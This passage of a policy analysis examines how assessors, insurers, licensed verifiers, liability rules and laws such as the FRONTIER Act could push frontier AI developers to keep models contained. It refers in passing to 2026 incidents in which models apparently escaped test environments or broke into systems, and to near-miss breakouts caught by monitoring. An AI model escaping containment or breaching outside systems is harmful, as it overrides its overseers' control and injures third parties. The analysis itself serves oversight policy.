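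Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not trained for. According to press reports, several employees had noticed problems with the software, but their managers discouraged them from speaking up. Some FAA staff also said their own managers had pressed them to approve parts of the aircraft quickly.

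The FAA had received warnings about its supervision for years. In 2012, government investigators confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to remove a Boeing administrator from the certification unit. In 2015, they reported that one FAA inspector responsible for almost 400 people doing certification work had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An AI company's internal safety team could know more about the company's containment than any outsider, but this history is a strong argument against letting such a team issue the certificate. It also shows that a public body can be lenient, and that legal authority does not help if the body lacks the staff to use it.

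### How independent today's AI assessors are

METR, which has produced much of the public evidence on AI companies' safety claims, says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but it depends on them for access. As described earlier, Anthropic could veto the publication of one METR review and provided most of the evidence for another. An assessor that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest it has resisted this pressure so far, but a legal right of access would protect it better.

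Critics have also accused some assessors of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Some people at METR have been criticized for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

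Independence rules usually cover connections like these, though the connections do not show that any finding was wrong. Such connections are hard to avoid because assessors recruit from a small research community. One Anthropic employee, for example, recently left to work at METR. People who have worked at AI companies know where to look for problems, so a lifetime ban on hiring them would make assessors less competent. Assessors could instead bar new staff from assessing their former employers for a few years. They could also require departing staff to wait before joining an AI company, so that the prospect of a job there influences their work less.

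Commercial assessors have more familiar conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it helped design the controls it examines. By this standard, Irregular should not certify the kind of test environments it built or ran for AI companies. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Schellman sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from such rules. But the White House accord of September 2026 does leave a gap, since it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires.

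Assessors have begun to write their own rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions in 2025, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an assessor should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The conditions are only a proposal, so an operator that dislikes them can look for an assessor that does not follow them.

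### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Several US bills would rely on licensed private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) agrees with the bills' supporters that private experts could judge frontier AI better than a government agency. But under most of these bills, developers would choose and pay the IVOs. Weil expects competition to then reward the most lenient IVO, as it did with credit rating agencies.

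Supporters reply that the government could revoke the license of any IVO that was too lenient. Weil objects that to do so, the government would need experts able to question an IVO's technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such experts would have much less need for IVOs. The objection is serious, but checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing all of them. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took the repeat readings, so the regulator did not need its own staff for them. Clark and Hadfield add that rival assessors would have a reason to expose one another's leniency, though competition among credit rating agencies seems to have encouraged leniency instead.

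Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which many people trust even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that people who buy an electrical appliance are usually the ones it might injure, so they want a reliable certificate, while an AI operator's customers have much less reason to care whether a certificate is reliable. Weil also notes that the laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if its assessments were wrong.

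Much of this dispute is about who hires the assessor, but licensing does not require that the developer do it. A regulator could assign licensed IVOs and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. This would remove most of the incentive for leniency that worries Weil, but also the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield rely on to encourage investment in better methods. Paying assessors for accuracy could replace some of that encouragement, but only if the regulator could tell which assessors were accurate. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurers, who would lose money if an assessment were wrong, would assess the developers themselves or hire someone to do it.

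## Insurance and the price of hidden risk

An insurer that assesses operators itself must learn the same things as any other assessor, but it also sets the terms of their cover. It can refuse to cover an operator, make the operator pay part of any loss, or change the premium as evidence comes in. The more these tools make up for what the insurer cannot see, the better premiums reflect hidden risk.

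### What an insurer can find out

A premium starts from the expected loss. For AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calculates this by multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, and adds a profit margin. Since insurers have few past claims, they would estimate the cost by attacking the system and the probability by testing it under normal conditions.

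A questionnaire is an insurer's cheapest source of information, but applicants often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so they suggest but do not prove that underwriters are too trusting.

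An insurer can discourage false answers by investigating after a loss and refusing to pay if the customer lied. In the running example, a weak operator has a 10% chance each year of a $500M loss, so a premium that matches its risk is $50M. If it claims to be strong, it pays only $5M. Lying is cheaper on average unless the insurer can prove the lie after at least 90% of losses. Refusing to pay would leave victims without compensation, so a compulsory scheme might make the insurer pay them first and then try to recover the money from the operator.

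Insurers can also make cover conditional on particular measures. Cyber insurers often require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity at login. An insurer of AI operators could require their staff to check every test environment for outside connections before each run. The insurer would have to inspect to make sure that staff did this, but it would not need to know exactly how much the checks reduced the risk.

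Experience rating adjusts a premium to the customer's own record. When escapes are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of an operator's quality. Five years without an escape should lower the common premium of $27.5M to only about $22.2M, while a single escape should raise it to about $45.9M. Near misses would be much more informative. Suppose strong operators have one breakout every ten years that monitoring stops in time, and weak operators have one a year. After five years without any, the insurer could be 99% sure that an operator was strong and charge it about $5.5M. But if every near miss an operator reports raises its premium, it has a reason to stop reporting them.

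Automatic monitoring would make the insurer less dependent on these reports. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from the record of an agent's actions, the customer's exposed assets and the contract terms. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. With one price for everybody, low-risk customers had overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. The simulation's loss estimates came from the researchers' own rules, so it shows how much detailed records could help if those rules were right. The paper also limits the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, which rules out most of what a frontier developer tests.

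### Sorting operators by retention

In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed whether insurers that cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones can get them to sort themselves by their choice of policy. In their model, insurers offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. High-risk customers choose full cover because they are more likely to need it, while low-risk customers accept part of any loss in return for the low rate.

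A single policy for everyone cannot last in this model. A rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price, which would attract only the low-risk customers and leave the first insurer with the rest. If there are very few high-risk customers, separate policies for the two groups can fail too, because both groups would prefer a common policy, and the market then has no stable outcome.

In the running example, the partial policy has a retention of *R* million dollars, which the operator pays itself after an escape. The fair premium for strong operators is 1% of the remaining loss, or 5 − 0.01*R* million dollars a year. A weak operator that buys the policy at this premium also expects to pay 10% of *R* each year, so its expected annual cost is 5 + 0.09*R* million dollars.

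| Retention | Premium | Expected cost, strong operator | Expected cost, weak operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5M | $5M | $5M |
| $100M | $4M | $5M | $14M |
| $222M | $2.8M | $5M | $25M |
| $400M | $1M | $5M | $41M |
| $500M | none | $5M | $50M |

A weak operator that cares only about average cost will pose as strong as long as doing so costs less on average than its own fair premium of $50M. The two are equal only when the retention is the whole $500M, and then nobody has any insurance. Retentions alone are therefore a poor way to separate weak operators of this kind from strong ones.

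Retentions work better when operators are averse to risk, as the customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model are. Suppose a large uninsured bill would disrupt an operator's business so badly that it counts each dollar of retained loss as two. A retention of about $237M is then enough to make weak operators choose full cover. Strong operators would accept that retention, and the added risk would cost them about $2.4M a year. But large companies usually care much less about risk than individuals do, and a small company may be unable to pay the retention. If it has only $50M to lose, the $237M retention raises its expected cost to just $7.6M.

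Retentions are more useful against hidden effort. An operator with a retention of *R* saves 0.09*R* a year by keeping its containment strong, so a retention above $222M justifies the $20M cost even if the insurer never inspects. That is 44% of the damage, the same share that customers would have to bear before they paid for strong containment. An operator that could strengthen its containment would then do so, unless it wrongly believed its containment was already strong.

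Inspections can do more than a retention to separate weak operators from strong ones. If weak operators pass the earlier test 10% of the time, applying saves them only $4.5M on average. Adding a $100M retention reduces this to $3.6M, so most of the deterrence comes from the inspection.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reaches a related result for professional firms that use AI, such as radiology practices. A firm can show clients that its staff still catch the machine's errors by promising to pay damages for those they miss, since a skilled firm expects to pay less often. But if an insurer backs part of the promise without auditing the firm, skilled and unskilled firms pay the same premium for that part. In Bauer's model, the amount that can distinguish skilled firms is at most the firm's own capital plus the insurer's capacity multiplied by the chance that an audit reveals the firm's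 skill, leaving out the insurer's markup. For a firm with $50M of its own and $450M from an insurer, that limit is $50M without audits and $275M if audits reveal its skill half the time. Similarly, a $500M policy is little evidence of how good an operator's containment is unless the insurer examined it.

### The case for mandatory insurance

Weil argues that insurers would have good reason to examine an operator's safety measures. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. In the running example, charging a weak operator a $5M premium costs the insurer an average of $45M a year, whereas the assessor tempted by a bribe in the previous section risked only about $2M. The insurer's money would also remain at risk for as long as the policy ran.

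Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it would not have to judge the safety of AI models. A policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, but the insurer would reassess the risk if there were a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights. Reassessment would help when containment that was adequate for one model is inadequate for a more capable one. Insurers would also charge more for systems they could not assess well, which would reward operators for giving them access.

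Critics doubt that anyone can price such new risks. Weil replies that insurers covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without a loss history, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover. But losing money on mistakes makes insurers careful only if the losses come soon enough. An insurer that charges five weak operators $5M each will probably go a year without a claim and look more successful than a cautious rival that lost those customers. The manager who set the price may have left before the first escape.

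### When insurance makes customers safer

Insurance can also make customers less careful, because they no longer bear the full loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies two conditions that must hold for insurance to reduce harm overall. First, uninsured customers must be taking too little care, perhaps because they could not pay for the damage, are racing competitors or are too optimistic. Second, insurers must have the means and the incentive to correct this. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), finds that the first condition holds for frontier AI but that meeting the second would require government action.

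Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones. They do better when they specialize in one industry, and best when their customers own them, as in a mutual. Competition can weaken their efforts, because once an insurer has helped a customer become safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without paying for the improvement. The effect of insurance also depends on the type of risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

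Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid legal responsibility. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches. Strict liability, which makes an operator pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence, would make responsibility harder to avoid.

Trout therefore opposes a broad duty to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of AI harm. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. Either the developers would form a mutual, or the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly. The price could be high, judging by Trout's figures for typical premiums and an estimate for catastrophic AI cover based on conversations with insurers.

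| Type of cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for $500M at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $0.25M to $2.5M |
| Errors by technology companies | 0.3% to 3% | $1.5M to $15M |
| Catastrophic AI harm (estimate) | 6% to 10% | $30M to $50M |

At the top of the last range, every operator in the running example would pay what a weak operator should pay. Trout expects few insurers to offer more than about $500M of coverage at any price without government pressure.

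The proposal also forbids developers to meet the duty with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. This ban is more debatable, because an operator that can afford a $500M loss bears the whole loss when it insures itself, and so already has the right incentive. Forcing a strong operator to buy outside cover could make it pay the common premium instead. Trout answers that a captive would not correct its parent's optimism or wish to outrun competitors. A captive also adds no money for losses that the parent cannot pay.

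### The record in other industries

Cyber insurance has been profitable without clearly making customers much safer. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims and related costs. This suggests that they had priced the market as a whole well enough, though Trout notes that it is weak evidence that they charged each customer the right amount. Exclusions and low limits also protected them. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

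Some evidence suggests that careful insurers reduce losses. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers, measured by claims as a share of premiums, widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better selection and security requirements. But ranking insurers by their results would produce a gap even if they differed only by luck. In a German survey that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

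Steam boilers suited insurers better than AI containment does. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together, and Weil credits insurers with building the inspection systems behind boiler safety. An inspector could check a boiler for corrosion, and the boiler would be in much the same condition a month later. An explosion would also wreck the owner's factory, so the owner wanted the inspector to find any corrosion. AI containment changes faster, and its failures mostly hurt people other than the operator.

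Car insurers have far more accidents to learn from. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings have pushed manufacturers to improve their designs. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the fall to these ratings. Monitoring individual drivers also seems to work. In a US study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, which helped reveal who they were, and those who accepted became 30% safer still.

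Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring against rare, severe accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance, and insurers then formed a pool that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for the problems they find. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A government report had estimated once in 20,000, but later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. This supports Weil's claim that insurers can price a risk with very little data. However, public regulators also inspected the plants, so their safety cannot be attributed to insurers alone.

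The size of the discount also matters. Trout and colleagues report that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. On a $50M premium, a 40% discount would save $20M, just enough to pay for strong containment in the running example, while a 25% discount would save $12.5M, which is too little.

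### AI cover in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance against AI failures is still "silent", meaning that it comes from older policies for cyber attacks, professional errors or general liability that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers are now adding exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings.

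Other insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. In September 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Separate AI policies typically cover invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. By July 2026 the highest limits were $50M.

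That is a tenth of the loss from one escape in the running example. If an operator had no money beyond its insurance, the fair premium on a $50M policy would be $0.5M for a strong operator and $5M for a weak one. The $4.5M difference would not pay for $20M of containment. Even with the $100M limit in Trout's broad version of the duty to insure, the difference would be only $9M. The limit would have to exceed $222M for insurance alone to make strong containment worthwhile.

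These policies also mainly cover businesses that build or use agents, while the escapes of 2026 happened at the companies that develop the underlying models. Three model providers account for more than 80% of use by businesses, so one faulty model could lead thousands of customers to file claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the provider's model. This exclusion protects insurers, but their premiums will not reflect how carefully the provider works.

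### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the standard's consortium, AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with outside tests every quarter and a new certificate every year. To limit invented answers, for example, it calls for filters that check whether an answer has support and for citations that users can see. An agent has to reach set scores in the tests, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 requires testing but sets no scores. AIUC revises the requirements every quarter.

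In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used examination of how well a service company controls its systems and protects data. Desai, whose firm audits against AIUC-1, welcomed combining established auditing with quarterly technical tests, but warned that better methods do not guarantee independent assessors. AIUC approves the auditors. KPMG, the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain a certificate, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders.

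Quarterly test scores are much more useful to an insurer than an annual questionnaire because they can show that an agent has become less reliable before the policy comes up for renewal. Claims data will eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, and the best evidence would compare them with similar uncertified agents. But AIUC-1 covers agents in business use and has no controls for the providers of the underlying models. A frontier operator could hold a certificate for its customer service agent while testing an unreleased model in an environment with an open connection.

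### Losses beyond the insurer's capital

An insurer cannot pay out more than it has, so losses beyond that amount do not raise the premium it charges. Suppose an operator has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion would pay at most $2 billion, so its premium would reflect only $2 million of the expected harm.

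Weil accepts this limit, but argues that the measures that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, also reduce catastrophic risk. That is plausible, but lower premiums would still give operators too little incentive to adopt them. If a strong operator also carries this catastrophic risk, a new measure that halved both risks would prevent $52.5M of expected harm a year but lower the fair premium by only $3.5M. The operator would reject the measure if it cost $10M.

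Losses can also exceed an insurer's capital when many customers have them at once. If ten strong operators have independent 1% risks, two escapes in one year are unlikely. If a fault at a shared contractor caused all ten escapes, the insurer would collect the same $50 million a year in fair premiums but owe $5 billion once in a hundred years. The misconfigured tests of 2026 involved several developers and one contractor, so a shared fault of this kind is realistic. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that adding customers does not remove a shared risk.

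One remedy is to make all frontier developers share what the responsible company cannot pay. US nuclear law works this way. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500M after an accident, all reactor operators together pay up to about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible beyond that. If five AI developers could each pay $20 billion, a pool would cover the full cost of the $100 billion catastrophe, and each member would want the others to be careful. Nuclear operators already inspect one another and share incident data through an industry body. But AI developers guard their secrets from competitors, and each might leave the inspecting to the rest. A catastrophe might also destroy much of the value of every AI company just when they had to pay.

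A public backstop is more reliable, since a government can pay when companies cannot. The US government shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Free protection gives operators less reason to prevent the losses it covers, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program had this effect. But governments tend to help after a disaster even if they never promised to. Agreeing in advance would let them charge for the protection and require better containment in return.

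Weil's third remedy is for courts to penalize near misses by adding punitive damages for the catastrophe an operator nearly caused. In the example, the insurer's capital leaves $98M a year of expected harm uncovered. If the operator has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, damages of $980M per near miss would make its expected annual damages equal that amount. The insurer could pay $980M, so if the policy covered punitive damages, the premium would reflect the catastrophic risk.

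The right amount of damages is hard to set. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% a year, the correct damages would be $98M, and no court could easily tell the two cases apart. Such large damages would also encourage operators to hide near misses, unless courts reduced them sharply for prompt reports. Some scholars want to limit punitive damages instead, because unpredictable awards make insurers less willing to offer cover.

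### Customers who pay for safer models

Customers can also reward safety by paying more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as bad advice from a chatbot. They bargain with the provider over its fee, so a safer model can earn the provider more even if accidents never harm the provider directly.

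The provider may still invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safer model would save its customers $30M and cost $20M to develop. If the provider could capture only half of the savings through higher fees, it would earn $15M, which is less than the development cost, so it would not develop the model. By contrast, the businesses that use the model generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each one take sales from its competitors. Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules increase investment, but very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

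The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It also assumes that businesses know how much the provider has invested in safety before they agree on a fee. If they didn't know, careful and careless providers would get the same fee, as in the market for lemons. Customers can learn how often a chatbot gives bad advice by using it, or sooner from a certificate such as AIUC-1. They can't learn by using it whether its developer's test environments are sealed, and few would pay much for sealed environments anyway, since escapes mainly harm other people.

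## What makes operators submit to assessment

An assessor can examine an operator's containment only if the operator allows it. In the running example, every operator must buy insurance, so each has a reason to seek a certificate that could cut its premium by $45M. Most AI companies don't have to buy such insurance. A government can instead require them to be assessed, or offer certified operators protection from lawsuits. Buyers can insist on a certificate, and operators can publicly promise to hire an assessor.

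These approaches bring different operators to assessment, which changes what a certificate means. Suppose there are 100 operators, half of them strong, and the earlier test passes 90% of strong operators and 10% of weak ones. If the law makes all of them take it, 45 strong and five weak operators earn certificates, and the certified group has an average expected loss of $9.5M. If the cost of applying keeps weak operators away, the average is $5M. A certificate from the same test is therefore less reliable for an insurer when everyone has to take it. However, an operator that expects to fail will take the test only if the law requires it.

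| What brings operators in | Which operators come | What a certificate then means |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | All above a size threshold, strong or weak | The operator passed, so everything depends on the test |
| Protection from lawsuits | Those that most fear being sued | Possibly high risk, unless careless operators stay liable |
| Buyers' conditions | Those that sell to demanding buyers | The product those buyers use meets a standard |
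| Public pledges | Well-known companies that want to look responsible | Whatever the companies and their assessors agree |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal for a legal duty is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

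The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
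| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50M and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises little could still pass. Commerce Department rules would therefore set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough.

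The bill defines safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a lenient test for a very useful model. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, so the model passes, even if a $20 million safeguard the developer never adopted would have halved the risk. A stricter definition would require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

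The rules on access are much stronger. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security precautions, but the IVO would have to describe in its report anything that limited its work. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not block a bad verdict. Anthropic could have blocked one in one of METR's reviews. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If an official thought a redaction went too far, Commerce could check it against the full report.

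The bill would also require an IVO to file a new report within seven days if it found, between regular reports, that an earlier favorable verdict no longer held. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check an IVO's findings. It could also repeat a random sample of assessments, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, though the bill does not require it to.

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding from Commerce, and a new one every 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions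 of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model under another name. The referral is the weak point, because an assessor chosen by the developer would have to make a report that could lead to the suspension of its client's model.

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1M a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10M a day. The first figure matches the penalty in the earlier inspection example, where inspecting about 11% of operators a year was enough to deter a lapse. But the penalty would be for breaking the bill's rules, for example by ignoring a published framework or refusing an IVO access, not for weak containment itself. A very large developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to an IVO's recommendations. Regulations that Commerce has yet to write would determine whether the developer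 had to carry them out.

The bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, so the $500M escape in the running example would usually fall below it. The duty to report incidents is broader, since it covers any loss of control over a frontier model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of learning that its models were responsible. Anthropic's break-ins would still have gone unreported for months, because the deadline starts only when a developer learns of an incident.

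Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the strongest that Congress has produced on frontier AI risk but sees two gaps. A research company with no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion without counting as very large, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue. Commerce could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

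Funding could be a larger problem. According to King, an earlier draft authorized $100M a year for the government's existing AI testing center. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules and no dedicated funding beyond fees that cover registration. An office without enough experts could not question an IVO's judgment, and Weil raises this objection to licensed assessors.

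The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law. But the ban on state rules covers developers of every size, while the federal audits cover only large ones, so a developer below the federal thresholds might face no mandatory audit.

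### State laws and the European Union

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits begin in January 2028. An auditor will assess a large developer's internal controls and check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The maximum penalties match New York's.

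The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to state officials. Developers must also keep the full report, but the law gives those officials no explicit right to see it. Illinois could therefore receive a report with the most important finding about the developer's containment removed, and have no routine way to check whether the removal was justified.

California has started with the assessors instead. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by January 2029, and that only registered auditors may then carry out AI audits needed to comply with state law. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January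 1. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that separate Californian standards would fragment regulation.

Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will register auditors, but frontier developers won't have to hire them. Virginia is still studying the idea, and its legislators could consider a bill to license IVOs in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

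Connecticut's plans include a pilot with up to five IVOs. A pilot of that size could show how long assessments take and whether operators grant enough access, but serious escapes are too rare for it to show that assessment prevents them. The state's legislature also passed a broader AI bill in 2026, which the governor indicated he would sign (LexBlog, 2026). Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* describes a voluntary program under the bill, effective October 1, in which businesses that use AI count as complying with certain state rules if they follow state-approved guidelines. Because the program is for users of AI, it does little to get the companies that need to contain frontier models to submit to assessment.

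The European Union relies more on a public regulator. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but the Act does not require them to hire an outside assessor. Providers can also sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluations unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

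The Code has some force because a law backs it. A provider that does not sign, such as Meta, still has to show the European Commission that it complies with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15M, whichever is higher. But the Act's duties apply to models that providers place on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for internal use can fall outside them.

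### Legal protection for certified operators

A safe harbor rewards operators for getting certified by protecting them from some lawsuits. With full immunity, victims of an escape cannot sue a certified operator. With a rebuttable presumption of due care, they can sue, but the court assumes that the operator was careful, and they win only if they prove otherwise. Early versions of SB 813 included a safe harbor, but McNerney's office does not list one among the signed law's features.

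Immunity can attract weak operators and put off strong ones. Suppose an operator has no insurance and must pay for any escape, whether or not it was careless. Immunity saves a strong operator $5M a year on average and a weak one $50M. Given each operator's chance of passing the test, applying is worth $4.5M to the strong one and $5M to the weak one. If an application costs $4.8M, only weak operators apply. An insurance discount does not have this effect in the running example, because it is worth the same $45M to any operator that gets it.

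A presumption can reverse the result. Suppose victims can prove carelessness in half of the escapes from weak operators and never wrongly win against a strong one. A certificate then saves a weak operator only $25M. Applying is therefore worth $2.5M to a weak operator and still $4.5M to a strong one. If applying costs between $2.5M and $4.5M, only strong operators will apply.

The two kinds of protection also affect operators differently after certification. Maintaining strong containment costs $20M a year, and the table shows whether a certified operator would gain by letting it lapse if nobody inspected.

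| Legal position of a certified operator | Expected liability, strong containment | Expected liability after a lapse | Yearly gain from a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5M | $50M | −$25M |
| Presumption that victims overcome in 50% of lapses | none | $25M | −$5M |
| Presumption that victims overcome in 20% of lapses | none | $10M | $10M |
| Full immunity | none | none | $20M |

Immunity does encourage an operator to have strong containment on the day of the test. An operator with strong containment would pay an average of $20.5M for containment and liability, compared with $45M for one with weak containment. But an operator gains nothing by reducing a risk that the test does not cover. In the earlier safety-case example, contractors' environments accounted for $25M a year of expected harm. If the assessor left those environments out, an immune operator would save nothing by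 fixing them. Insurers would also lose their reason to inspect, since they would have no claims to pay.

If courts presume that the operator was careful, strong containment is worth its cost without inspections only if victims overcome that presumption in at least 40% of lapses. That could be difficult, because the operator holds the logs, network settings and emails that would prove its carelessness. The law could help by giving courts the assessor's full report and by ending the presumption if the operator hid a fault or changed its systems without telling the assessor.

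A presumption may also attract few operators. In an ordinary negligence case, victims already have to prove that the operator was careless, so the presumption adds little unless the law also requires stronger proof. It is more valuable where the operator would otherwise have to pay damages regardless of fault, as in this example. A legislature that wants to keep operators careful can therefore offer only a smaller reward for certification.

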